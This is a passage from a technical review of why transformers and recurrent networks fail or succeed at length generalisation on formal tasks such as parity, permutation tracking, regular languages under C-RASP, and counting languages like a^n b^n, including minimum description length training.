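Hahn and Rofin's experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers on four functions at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten runs for each combination. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for the three less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, sharpness jumped at the same moment the loss suddenly dropped. They also trained networks on part of the table of a random function of ten bits. The networks filled in the rest with values that made the function less sensitive than the original, so the bias affects how transformers generalize as well as what they can fit.

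The theorem describes the loss surface but not the path training takes across it. It is exact only in the limit of long strings, and it covers only transformers without the causal mask used in text generators. But it gives a good account of why networks can learn parity on 25-bit strings and still fail on longer ones. It also applies beyond parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies the same growth in sensitivity in multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether one node of a graph can be reached from another.

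### Permutations and parallel shortcuts

The parity of a string depends only on how many 1s it contains, but the result of a series of swaps also depends on their order. If the starting arrangement is ABCDE, swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives BCADE. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, and mathematicians call the set of all rearrangements, together with the operation of carrying out one after another, the group S5. An automaton that tracks the arrangement needs 120 states, because counting how often each swap occurred is not enough to determine the arrangement.

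A network with a fixed number of layers may still be able to do this task on strings of moderate length, because it can combine the rearrangements without working through them from left to right. With eight rearrangements, the first layer can merge neighbouring pairs into four, the second can merge those into two, and the third can merge the two into one. This works because (ab)(cd) gives the same result as ((ab)c)d. A hundred rearrangements need seven such rounds, and a thousand need ten. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers can simulate every finite automaton in this way, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

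Some automata need even fewer layers. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can count the 1s and the small network after it can store which counts are odd. Liu and colleagues show that a fixed number of layers is enough for every automaton that can be built from such counters and resettable memory cells. This class includes tracking four objects but not five. No transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic precision can track S5 at every length, unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

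Liu and colleagues call any such solution a shortcut because it uses far fewer layers than there are symbols. Unlike a statistical shortcut, it can be a correct way to compute the answer. They trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols with every position labeled with the correct state. For every automaton, including parity and S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same length, though training was very unstable. These results are compatible with the failures Chiang and Cholak reported, because labels at every position include the answers for short prefixes, which are much easier to learn from, and because the best of 20 runs is weak evidence about a typical run.

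The shortcuts failed when the strings changed. In random strings of 100 bits, nearly all counts of 1s lie between 35 and 65. When Liu and colleagues altered the proportion of 1s, accuracy on parity fell, most of all for counts that had been rare in training. The network had apparently learned to count the 1s and look up whether the count was odd in a stored table, which had no entry for unfamiliar counts. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings, and randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped only partly. An LSTM stayed at 100% in all these tests. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects the stored table to the oscillating loss that Chiang and Cholak observed, since a function that alternates at every count has high curvature.

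Liu and colleagues did not work out in detail which algorithms most of their networks used. Li, Guo and Andreas did this for permutations in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). They ran a network on two sequences that differed only in the first move, copied part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. The stretch of the sequence that mattered roughly doubled with each layer, as it would if the network merged pairs. If the network had updated the state once per layer, the stretch would have grown by one position each time. Probes for the current arrangement also showed the doubling. Across the sizes and architectures they tested, they found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

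Some of the networks merged pairs throughout. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out 60 of the 120 arrangements, and then used merging to identify the correct one among the remaining 60. The second method was less reliable and sometimes did much worse on long sequences. The method a network learned varied from run to run, but Li and colleagues could steer it with a preliminary training task. Parity is hard for networks to learn, but it can still be a convenient first step because it needs few layers and the fragility that Hahn and Rofin describe becomes severe only as the strings grow.

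### How much data each network needs

Failures on longer strings might matter little if training could cover every length that will occur in use. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much data this would take. Their main task is modular addition, in which the network receives n numbers between 0 and m−1 and must give the remainder of their sum on division by m. With m = 2 this is parity. For the input 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and m = 5, the running remainders are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, so the answer is 0. They compared three kinds of supervision:

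- Final answer only. The network sees the input and the target 0.
- Chain of thought. After the whole input, the network learns to write 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.
- Aligned labels. The network learns to output each running remainder at the moment it reads the corresponding number.

For each combination of network, supervision, modulus and maximum length, the researchers searched for the smallest sufficient training set. They tried up to 20 sizes, with 15 runs per size (three learning rates with five random starts each). A size was sufficient if at least one run reached nearly zero error on unseen sequences from the same distribution. Training sets could contain up to 16 million sequences where that many existed. The moduli ranged from 2 to 100 and the maximum lengths from 5 to 30, and the study took more than 200,000 training runs. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one. The table gives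 the number of training sequences needed when lengths vary evenly between 2 and 20.

| Task | Network | Final answer only | Chain of thought | Aligned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | Not learned | 744 | 2,000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 64 | 13,400 | 2 |
| Addition modulo 5 | Transformer | Not learned | 1,700 | 2,000,000 |
| Addition modulo 5 | LSTM | Not learned | 68,100 | 80 |

For addition modulo 5, the transformer needs about 1,700 sequences with chain of thought and about 2 million with aligned labels. This is more than a thousandfold increase, although Ebrahimi and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude. The two formats contain the same running remainders and differ only in when the network has to produce them. With chain of thought, the network can read the previous remainder from its own output and add one number, whereas with aligned labels it has to compute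 each remainder from the inputs in a single pass through six layers.

The LSTM instead learns better from aligned labels, because they show it the state it should hold after each symbol. There are only 25 combinations of a remainder and a new number modulo 5. Eighty sequences with an average length of 11 contain about 880 labelled updates, so the whole rule appears many times. Chain of thought is much harder for an LSTM because it first has to store the entire input in its hidden state. Another recurrent network in the study, which multiplies its hidden state by a different matrix for each symbol, needed only ten sequences with aligned labels.

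The effect of length supports the same conclusion. As the maximum length rises from 5 to 10, 20 and 30, the number of sequences the LSTM needs for modulus 5 with aligned labels falls from 153 to 107, 80 and 47, because longer sequences contain more examples of the same update. The transformer does not benefit comparably. With chain of thought it needs only 34 sequences if all of them have 30 numbers, but 1,100 if their lengths vary between 2 and 10. A plausible reason is that the transformer has to match each written remainder with the right input number, and the distance between the two is constant only when all inputs have the same length.

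To test directly whether learning at one length helps at another, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint.

Here Nₙ is the number of sequences a network needs to learn only length n, and N_joint is the number one network needs to learn all lengths from 2 to L together. A factor well above 1 means the lengths share a mechanism, a factor of about 1 means the network learns each length separately, and a factor below 1 means learning one length interferes with learning others. For addition modulo 5, the recurrent networks scored far above 1 with aligned labels and with final answers only. The transformer scored near or below 1 in all three formats. With chain of thought it scored only 0.28, so one transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as separate transformers for each length combined. The pattern was the same on S5.

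Sharing was also associated with length generalisation. On sequences twice as long as any in training, the LSTM with aligned labels was almost always perfect for moduli up to 20, whereas the transformer performed at chance in every format.

These figures are minimums for small networks, each taken from the best of 15 runs. They also favor chain of thought, because the researchers fed the correct earlier steps back to the network during validation, so one mistake could not cause others. This advantage makes the transformer's 0.28 more striking, since it comes from its best format. The result is strong evidence that a transformer can achieve nearly perfect in-distribution accuracy without using one update rule at every length.

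### Adding the missing steps

Chain of thought removes the difficulty that Hahn and Rofin identified. To write the parity of the first i bits, a network needs only the parity of the first i−1 and the next bit, so each step depends on two symbols and its sensitivity stays bounded. In their experiments, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. Liu and colleagues also trained transformers to write out the states, with an attention bias towards recent positions, and these networks kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and on strings with unfamiliar proportions of 1s. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers failed at double the training length even with chain of thought, so besides writing the steps, a network must find the right inputs for each step at any distance.

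Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, regard chain of thought as an inefficient workaround for something a network should do internally. In a transformer, an updated state that depends on the previous state must sit in a higher layer, so a state that changes with every input moves up through the layers until none remain. Running the same layers several times, as looped transformers do, adds depth, but any fixed number of loops still limits the number of updates. Mozer and colleagues argue that tracking a state indefinitely requires a connection from one input step to the next, and that training must then process the steps in order.

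Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a connection in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*. The model's lower layers process all known symbols in parallel. Its upper layers work through the symbols in order, combining the lower layers' output at each symbol with their own final state from the previous one. After training on strings of at most 40 bits, two of the five ways of dividing eight layers into lower and upper gave 100% accuracy on parity at 256 bits in all three runs. An ordinary eight-layer transformer scored 50%.

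For five objects, the training sequences had 32 swaps and the test sequences had 256. The best version found the correct final arrangement 97% of the time. The ordinary transformer did so less than 1% of the time, as would guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. At 512 swaps, the best version's accuracy fell to 56%, with large differences between runs. Removing the connection between steps reduced accuracy on both tasks to chance, so the connection accounts for the gains. It also slows training. In one timing test with the layers split evenly, a training step was more than four times as fast without it.

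The 97% applies only to an easier S5 task, in which every move is a single swap or no change. When the moves could be any of the 120 rearrangements, all versions of the network stayed near chance. The swap task has 1,320 combinations of arrangement and move to learn, compared with 14,400 in the full task, and the researchers trained for 2,000 steps on each. More training might narrow the gap, but the results don't show whether it would.

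Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, used the other kind of recurrence. Their looped transformer runs the same layers once for every swap, so its depth grows with the length of the sequence, which avoids the fixed limit that Mozer and colleagues describe. They trained it on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps of five coloured balls and gave it only the final arrangement as a target. All three networks in the table below learned the training lengths. The table shows the percentage of longer sequences for which each network placed all five balls correctly.

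| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, one layer | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Looped, four wider layers | 99.4 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary transformer, twelve layers | 38.1 | 0.0 |

The gains depended heavily on the form of the input. The one-layer looped network scored 90.6% when each swap was a single symbol and the network received no position numbers. Adding standard position numbers cut the score to 18.0%. When the researchers also spelled out each swap as a short sentence, it fell to 0.3%, although the network still scored perfectly on the training lengths.

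At 40 to 80 swaps, even the strongest looped networks were near chance. Running extra loops at test time extended their range somewhat, but they still eventually failed. They may have learned an update that is only approximately right, so that small errors build up with each repetition. The simple recurrent networks that Delétang and colleagues examined on parity had an advantage because their hidden states fell into a few separate clusters. An update that returns the state to the correct cluster also removes the small errors from earlier steps.

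## Which regular languages transformers extend to longer strings

It is hard to tell from an automaton's appearance whether transformers will extend its language to longer strings. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) compares two regular languages that look almost alike. The language (ab+bbaa)* contains every string that joins copies of ab and bbaa in any order, such as abbbaaab. The language (ab+aabb)* does the same with ab and aabb. The researchers trained transformers on strings of at most 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The transformers kept working on (ab+bbaa)* but failed on (ab+aabb)*.

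Whether a transformer extends a regular language to longer strings depends on whether it can work out the automaton's state by counting, not on the automaton's size. Transformers do better on (ab+bbaa)*, whose smallest automaton has five states, than on (ab+aabb)*, whose smallest automaton has four. These counts leave out the reject state for strings that can no longer be completed.

### From RASP-L to C-RASP

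In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues suggested looking for a short program instead of a small automaton. They used RASP-L, a programming language whose instructions imitate what a transformer's layers can do. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and no shorter program matches it on the training lengths but fails on longer inputs.

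*Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested the conjecture on many more tasks and found evidence against it. Cheng generated 1,382 tasks on binary strings by automatically combining RASP-L instructions, keeping only the shortest of any programs that behaved identically, and trained transformers on 137 of the tasks. The networks were nearly perfect at the training lengths but almost never produced a fully correct output for longer inputs. In about 13% of cases, they wrote the right symbols but failed to stop. A network that had to write the input's most frequent symbol once was right for 92% of inputs of 91 to 100 symbols. A network that had to repeat that symbol once for every input symbol scored zero, but its score rose to 90% when Cheng supplied the correct output length.

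These results are weaker evidence against the conjecture than they appear to be. Zhou and colleagues' programs compute the next output symbol from everything written so far, while Cheng's convert the whole input into the whole output at once. Copying is trivial when the whole output is produced at once, because each output symbol is the input symbol at the same position. It is harder for a network that writes one symbol at a time, which must locate its position in the input again at every step. The thesis is also inconsistent about the training lengths. It gives them as 21 to 30, then counts that range among the failures on longer inputs.

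RASP-L can't settle the matter, because it has no complete definition and so offers no way to prove that a task lacks a program. C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, has an exact one. A C-RASP program computes values at each position of a string, using only that position and the ones before it. It can

- check which symbol is at the position,
- combine true-or-false values with "and", "or" and "not",
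- count the positions so far at which some condition holds,
- add, subtract and compare counts.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a short program that recognises balanced brackets nested at most four deep, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one. The program computes d, the number of a's so far minus the number of b's, and accepts if d stays between 0 and 4 throughout and ends at 0. If the upper limit is 1 instead of 4, the program recognises (ab)*.

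For (ab+bbaa)*, d is not quite enough, because it is −1 both after b and after bba. The next symbol must be b in one case and a in the other. A second count separates them:

1. Let d be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's so far.
2. Let r be the number of positions so far where d = −2, minus the number of positions so far that hold an a and have d = 0.
3. Call a position valid if (d, r) is (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (−2, 1) or (−1, 1).
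4. Accept if the number of invalid positions is zero and d is 0 at the end.

Each of the five pairs corresponds to one state of the automaton. On bbaaab the program computes the following values:

| Symbol | b | b | a | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C-RASP can count 1s but has no program for parity, because a program has a fixed number of comparisons and parity would need another threshold for every additional 1. Checking whether two counts are equal, by contrast, takes a single threshold, at a difference of zero, at any string length.

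### A guarantee for an idealised learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turns the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each positive integer n, the learner considers all transformers that can read up to n symbols and give the correct output on every input of length up to n/2. From these it picks a transformer Tₙ whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity measure adds up the numbers of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the sizes of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends on position alone. This penalty discourages accidental attention between positions too far apart to have occurred together in training.

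The theorem guarantees that if a C-RASP program computes the target, then for every n from some N₀ onwards, Tₙ is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols, twice the length it had to fit. For networks with position vectors, the guarantee extends to programs that can also check whether a position is, say, even, and look a fixed distance back. A program needs the position check to recognize the strings of a's with even length.

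The proof resembles the analysis of learners in Gold's setting. Because a C-RASP program gives the learner a solution of limited complexity, the learner never chooses one above that limit. Infinitely many transformers fall within the limit, but they implement only finitely many distinct algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner drops it once the training data include that length. Once all the wrong algorithms have been dropped, only correct ones remain. Like Gold's learner with an informant, this one gets no signal when it has reached N₀.

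In real training, unlike in the idealisation, networks see only a sample of the strings, and gradient descent does not search for the least complex network that fits. Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights tend to keep the position penalty small in wide networks. Their argument supports the idealisation but is not a proof about training.

The theorem is also weaker for targets outside the class. It implies that the complexity of the chosen transformers must grow without limit for these targets, but each transformer could still be correct up to length n. It doesn't rule out generalisation to double the length, so the evidence that transformers fail on such targets comes mainly from experiments.

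To show that some tasks lie outside the class, Huang and colleagues imagine the work shared between Alice, who has the first half of a string of 2N symbols, and Bob, who has the second. If the target is in the class, Alice's message to Bob only has to grow with the logarithm of N, because he mainly needs her counts, and a count of up to N takes about log N bits. But to check whether the two halves are identical, Bob may need all N of her symbols. So no program in the class can copy arbitrary strings, and a similar argument excludes the addition of long numbers. Copying is possible if no symbol repeats, because the network can find its place by locating the symbol it has just written. In experiments, transformers generalised when copying strings without repeated symbols but failed when symbols repeated.

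Another excluded language, which looks far easier, contains the strings of a's, b's and e's whose last symbol other than e is a b. An automaton needs only two states to recognize it, and a recurrent network can overwrite its memory at each a or b. Transformers have trouble with it because counts show how many a's and b's there were, but not which came last. Sensitivity does not explain the trouble, since changing a symbol usually matters only near the end of the string.

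Huang and colleagues tested their predictions on 17 regular languages from earlier work, all of which LSTMs handle well. They found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages and failed on the other four. A string counted as correct only if the network identified every permitted next symbol at every position. The researchers chose the training settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, so only strings longer than that give an independent test.

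### Deciding which regular languages have a program

Until 2026, classifying a new language took ingenuity, either to write a program for it or to prove that no such program exists. Yang, Veseli and colleagues then found a procedure that determines, for any regular language, whether transformers without position vectors extend it to longer strings.

The theory starts from the algebra of an automaton, in which each string maps every state to a state. Two strings with the same map are interchangeable. An automaton has finitely many of these maps, and applying two in succession always gives a map in the same set. Parity has two maps, "stay" and "switch". In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that every finite automaton decomposes into flip-flops, which remember the last setting, and simple groups, of which parity is the smallest example. That decomposition doesn't help here because C-RASP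 can express neither flip-flops nor simple groups, and no finite automaton can perform C-RASP's basic operation, unlimited counting.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues therefore use the integers under addition as their basic part. They "divide" the automaton by a counter, which means finding out how much of the state the counter reveals and leaving the rest for further counters. In a version that works directly on the automaton, the procedure runs as follows:

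1. Split the automaton into groups of states that can all reach one another, and treat each group separately.
2. Look for a weight E(s) for each symbol s and a total V(q) for each state q, all whole numbers, such that V(q) = V(p) + E(s) whenever s moves the automaton from p to q.
3. States with different totals are now distinguishable. Repeat step 2 with weights that can also depend on the distinctions made so far.
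4. If every state ends up distinguishable, a program exists. If a round adds no new distinction, there is none.

The equations in step 2 require a counter to return to the same total whenever the automaton returns to the same state. Otherwise the counter would drift further with each trip around a loop until it was beyond every constant in the program, and comparing it with them would give no more information. Solving the equations takes little time, and every successful round separates more states, so the procedure runs in time polynomial in the size of the automaton.

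For parity, two 1s lead back to the starting state, so 2E(1), and therefore the weight E(1), must be 0. The counter then gives no information. The weights must also be 0 for (ab+bba)*, because ab requires the weights of a and b to cancel and bba has an extra b. Yang, Veseli and colleagues use this language to show the limits of a quicker test they devised, since the language passes the test but has no program.

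The two languages in the opening pair differ only in the second round. For both, the first round produces the weights +1 for a and −1 for b, which give the difference d. In (ab+aabb)*, d is 1 both after a and after aab, but another a may follow only in the first case. A further counter would have to change by 0 over ab and over aabb. But aabb is ab with another ab inserted in the middle, and the counter changes by the same amount on the outer a and b in both blocks. The inserted ab must therefore add 0, which leaves the counter at the same value after a and after aab. In (ab+bbaa)*, d stays at 0 or above during ab and at 0 or below during bbaa, so a counter can update differently in the two blocks, as r does in the program above.

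To test the theory, Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained small transformers on 125 regular languages, using 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols per language. The networks had to give the state of the language's automaton after every symbol. On languages with a C-RASP program, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths, in tests of up to 500 symbols. On the others, it collapsed soon after 50 symbols. The pattern held with ten times as much training data. It also held for a second set of 50 languages, which were more complex, with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

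The researchers chose the network size for each language by accuracy on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five runs that were perfect at the training lengths. Because this selection favours success, it makes the failures on languages outside C-RASP more convincing, but the successes on languages inside C-RASP are better evidence of what transformers can learn than of what they usually learn.

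The test conditions were also unusual. The networks had no position vectors, and the researchers put a separator after each symbol and asked for the state only there, so that a network could not simply read the state off the current symbol. Position vectors would let transformers handle more languages, but no procedure yet decides which ones. Labelling every state also gave the networks more help than a yes or no for each string would have. Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell trained transformers to classify whole strings and reported in 2025 that the transformers failed to generalise on languages outside a narrower class than C-RASP. Yang, Veseli and colleagues suspect that the results differed because of the training task and because that study included only three relevant languages. They did not run the classification task themselves, so the disagreement is still open.

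### How long the training strings must be

The guarantee for the idealised learner gives no value for N₀, but one is easy to find for a learner that considers only finite automata. If two automata, each with at most n states, recognise different languages, they disagree on some string of at most 2n − 2 symbols, so correct labels for all strings up to that length determine the language.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that C-RASP has no comparable formula bounding the length at which two different programs of a given size first disagree. If a computable bound existed, a computer could decide whether a program accepts at least one string by running it on every string up to that length. A C-RASP program can check whether a string encodes a whole-number solution to a system of polynomial equations, where the number of times each symbol occurs gives the value of a variable. The computer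 could therefore decide which systems have solutions, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for all systems.

The training length needed in the worst case therefore grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. This holds even for programs that count over the results of other counts only once, which correspond to transformers with two layers. The proof relies on programs for non-regular languages, but knowing that the target is regular doesn't remove the problem, because a transformer can also represent non-regular languages that agree with the target on all the training strings.

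The researchers did find a bound on training length for a smaller class of programs, which matches transformers with fixed numerical precision. These programs can compare a count with a constant, as in "at least five a's", but can't subtract one count from another. Training strings of length exponential in the program's size are enough for this class, and in the worst case at least one string of that length is necessary.

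*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the bound on the number of training strings needed from doubly exponential to exponential in the program's size, both for the fixed-precision class and for programs that never count over other counts. The improvement comes from measuring strings in compressed form, where a run of a thousand a's is written as one a with the exponent 1000. If two programs in either class differ, the shortest string that distinguishes them may be exponentially long, but some distinguishing string has a compressed form of only polynomial length.

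This helps explain an apparent counterexample to the theory, the language of strings that contain an even number of a's and at most k a's. For every k this language has a C-RASP program, which can list the permitted counts 0, 2, 4 and so on. Yet transformers fail to generalise on it even when k is only 50. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the program's size grows with k, so their bound on the number of training strings is exponential in k. A program that checks for more than k a's only has to store k in binary, so the bound for that task is polynomial in k. In their experiments, transformers generalised much better on that task than on the even-count language. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an upper bound doesn't show that a network needs that many strings.

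Neither of these classes includes even (ab)*. Fixed-precision programs can't keep track of the difference between two counts, and a program that never nests one count inside another can't distinguish abab from aabb. There are still no practical bounds for most of the languages on which transformers do generalise.

### What chain of thought adds

Chain of thought greatly increases what a transformer can compute, but the network must learn steps that still work when the chain is longer than any in training. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that this requirement removes much of the gain. If a C-RASP program can produce every step and the set of symbols is fixed, then circuits of fixed depth with majority gates can compute the final answer. The problems these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰, which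 also contains everything that ordinary transformers can do without intermediate steps. Tracking five objects is outside TC⁰, under the same widely held assumption as before. For such tasks, the idealised learner will eventually fail if test lengths grow fast enough relative to training lengths.

The two obstacles, both familiar from C-RASP, are finding the right place in a long string that contains repeats and finding the most recent value of something that has changed many times. Kraus and colleagues overcome the first by giving every position its own label, which they call a signpost. They overcome the second by having the network write down changes instead of values. If a bit starts at 0, it is 1 exactly when the record has more changes from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, so the network can find the current value by counting. With these two methods and an unlimited supply of signposts, a chain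 of thought can simulate any Turing machine with a length guarantee, and the number of written steps grows only in proportion to the machine's running time and the length of its input.

Parity is in TC⁰, so a suitable format is enough without signposts. For the input 1101, the network writes "even, odd, even, odd". It alternates until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input, and the last word is the answer. It never has to find the next unread bit, the step that makes the usual running record of the parity hard to extend to longer strings.

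Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. On parity, a format that recorded changes was robust at double the training length, where an ordinary chain of thought failed. On five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. These figures come from the best three runs, which the researchers selected using examples that included longer inputs.

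The guarantee with signposts still assumes an idealised learner. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* studies gradient descent on synthetic state-tracking tasks, and proves that how far the learned reasoning extends depends on the task's algebraic structure. Kraus and colleagues note that this proof, too, requires a growing set of symbols, with an identifier for each step.

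## Counting: strings of n a's followed by n b's

The language aⁿbⁿ contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and every longer string of the same form. It has a short C-RASP program, since counting is the basic operation of C-RASP, and an LSTM can recognise it by using its memory cell as a counter. Yet LSTMs trained on short strings usually succeed up to some length and fail on longer strings. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) attributes this failure to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. It argues that more data, more training steps or a wider search over settings would not help.

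In most of these experiments, the network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol, including an end marker. During the a's, the next symbol could be another a or the first b. After the first b, the string must continue with n−1 more b's and then the end marker, so the network has to count to predict the end marker at the right point.

### An LSTM that counts exactly

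Lan and colleagues built a small counting LSTM by setting its weights by hand. A bias of 127 pushes the forget gate and the input gate to almost exactly 1. The new value added to the cell is tanh(127), which is almost exactly 1, when the network reads a, and tanh(−127), almost exactly −1, when it reads b. On aaabbb, the count and the possible next symbols change as follows:

| Symbol read | start | a | a | a | b | b | b |
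|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Possible next symbols | a, end | a, b | a, b | a, b | b | b | end |

After a b, the output layer only has to distinguish a positive count from zero. Two other cells and the output gate let it recognise the start of the string and the run of a's. The network gives the correct probabilities wherever two symbols are possible.

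The gates have to be very close to 1. Suppose the forget gate is 0.999 and everything else is perfect. After 20 a's, the cell returns to zero after about 19.6 b's, which is close enough to give the right answer. After 100 a's, it returns to zero after only about 91 b's. This network would get short training strings right but predict the end too early on long ones.

### Where trained networks stop

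Gers and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, presented LSTMs as the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language, aⁿbⁿcⁿ. In 2001 they trained an LSTM on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 30, and it was correct up to n = 1,000. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, used a different training algorithm. Trained on only the ten shortest strings of aⁿbⁿcⁿ, their network worked for n up to 1,000 and more.

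In 2018 Gail Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100, and it accepted invalid strings by n = 256. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, trained ten LSTMs, identical except for their starting weights, on aⁿbⁿcⁿ. All ten reached a similar loss but first failed at different lengths. On a string of 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, an LSTM with 36 hidden units predicted the end after 997 b's. Larger networks learned faster and more stably but did not necessarily generalise further.

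These studies used different amounts of data and defined success differently, so Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, proposed a score that is higher when a network generalizes further from fewer examples. A network scores b if it trains on 1,000/b strings and then passes a test on the next 1,000 × b strings after the longest one in training. The highest score they tested for was 10, which requires training on 100 strings and passing a test on 10,000.

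Scores on aⁿbⁿ depended heavily on how many mistakes were allowed. All four kinds of network scored 10 when they could get 0.5% of the predictable symbols wrong. But a network that always predicts b after the first b gets only the end marker wrong in a string with 1,000 b's. With no mistakes allowed, the LSTM and an LSTM with a stack fell below 1, and a network with a more flexible external memory fell to 1. Only the network trained by minimum description length, which adds the size of the network to the loss, still scored 10. It was trained on strings with n up to 20 and was correct up to n = 35,000, the largest n tested.

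Under the strict rule, minimum description length gave the best score on three of the six languages but scored below 1 on the other three, including aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The method also searched for the network's architecture as well as its weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of minimum description length.

### Counting the bits

Minimum description length treats learning as compression. The best network is the one that minimises

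|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data with the network's help. A symbol to which the network gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a certain symbol costs nothing and a symbol with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits. Summed over the data, this is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting symbols. The only new term is |H|.

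Suppose that after each a, the string continues with another a with probability 0.7 and switches to b with probability 0.3. A string with 21 a's then has a probability of about 0.00024 and takes 12 bits to encode. If such a string occurs once among 500 training strings, a network that has memorised this frequency gives it a probability of 1/500, and it takes only 9 bits. But in the code that Lan and colleagues use for whole numbers, just writing down 21 takes 11 bits, so storing the exception uses more bits than the 3 it saves. If the string kept occurring far more often than the rule predicts, storing it would save more bits than it used.

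Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, give figures for complete networks. They compared a correct counting network with one that a search had selected only for its fit to the training data, under a cap on network size:

| Network | Bits for the network | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 139 | 1,532 | 1,671 |
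| Selected for fit alone | 430 | 1,488 | 1,918 |

The network selected for fit encoded the data in 44 fewer bits, but describing the network itself took 291 more. On a test set with much longer strings, its loss was 13% above the optimum, even after the researchers corrected for valid symbols that it had given zero probability.

The size of a network in bits depends on how it is encoded. Lan, Abudy and their colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 1/10 takes 13 bits, while 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57. Common regularisers, which are penalties meant to prevent overfitting, instead penalise weights by their magnitude. L1 adds up their absolute values and L2 adds up their squares, so both penalise 0.1 more than 0.02234.

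In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) minimised the total with a genetic algorithm, which kept 125,000 networks, repeatedly copied the better ones with random changes, and discarded the worse ones. From 500 strings of aⁿbⁿ, it found a network with a single hidden unit, which adds 2 for each a and subtracts 1 at every letter. The network is small enough for the researchers to trace every unit through a string. They proved that its probabilities are correct for every n, to within one part in a million, which is much stronger evidence of a learned rule than any test score.

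The search sometimes missed a better network. For nested brackets of two kinds, it returned a network with a total of 148,497 bits, although a hand-built network with a stack totaled only 147,804.

### Whether the loss is at fault

To separate the effect of the training objective from that of the architecture, Lan and colleagues (2024) used a single architecture, an LSTM with three hidden units. They trained it by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations, varying the regulariser, the amount of data, the starting weights and other settings. The best network was trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few, because its memory cell counted up and down but gradually lost part of the count.

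They then compared this network with the hand-built one under each objective. The table gives the lowest training loss they found near each network, with the L1 and L2 penalties multiplied by 0.1, the smallest coefficient they tried.

| Objective | Hand-built LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
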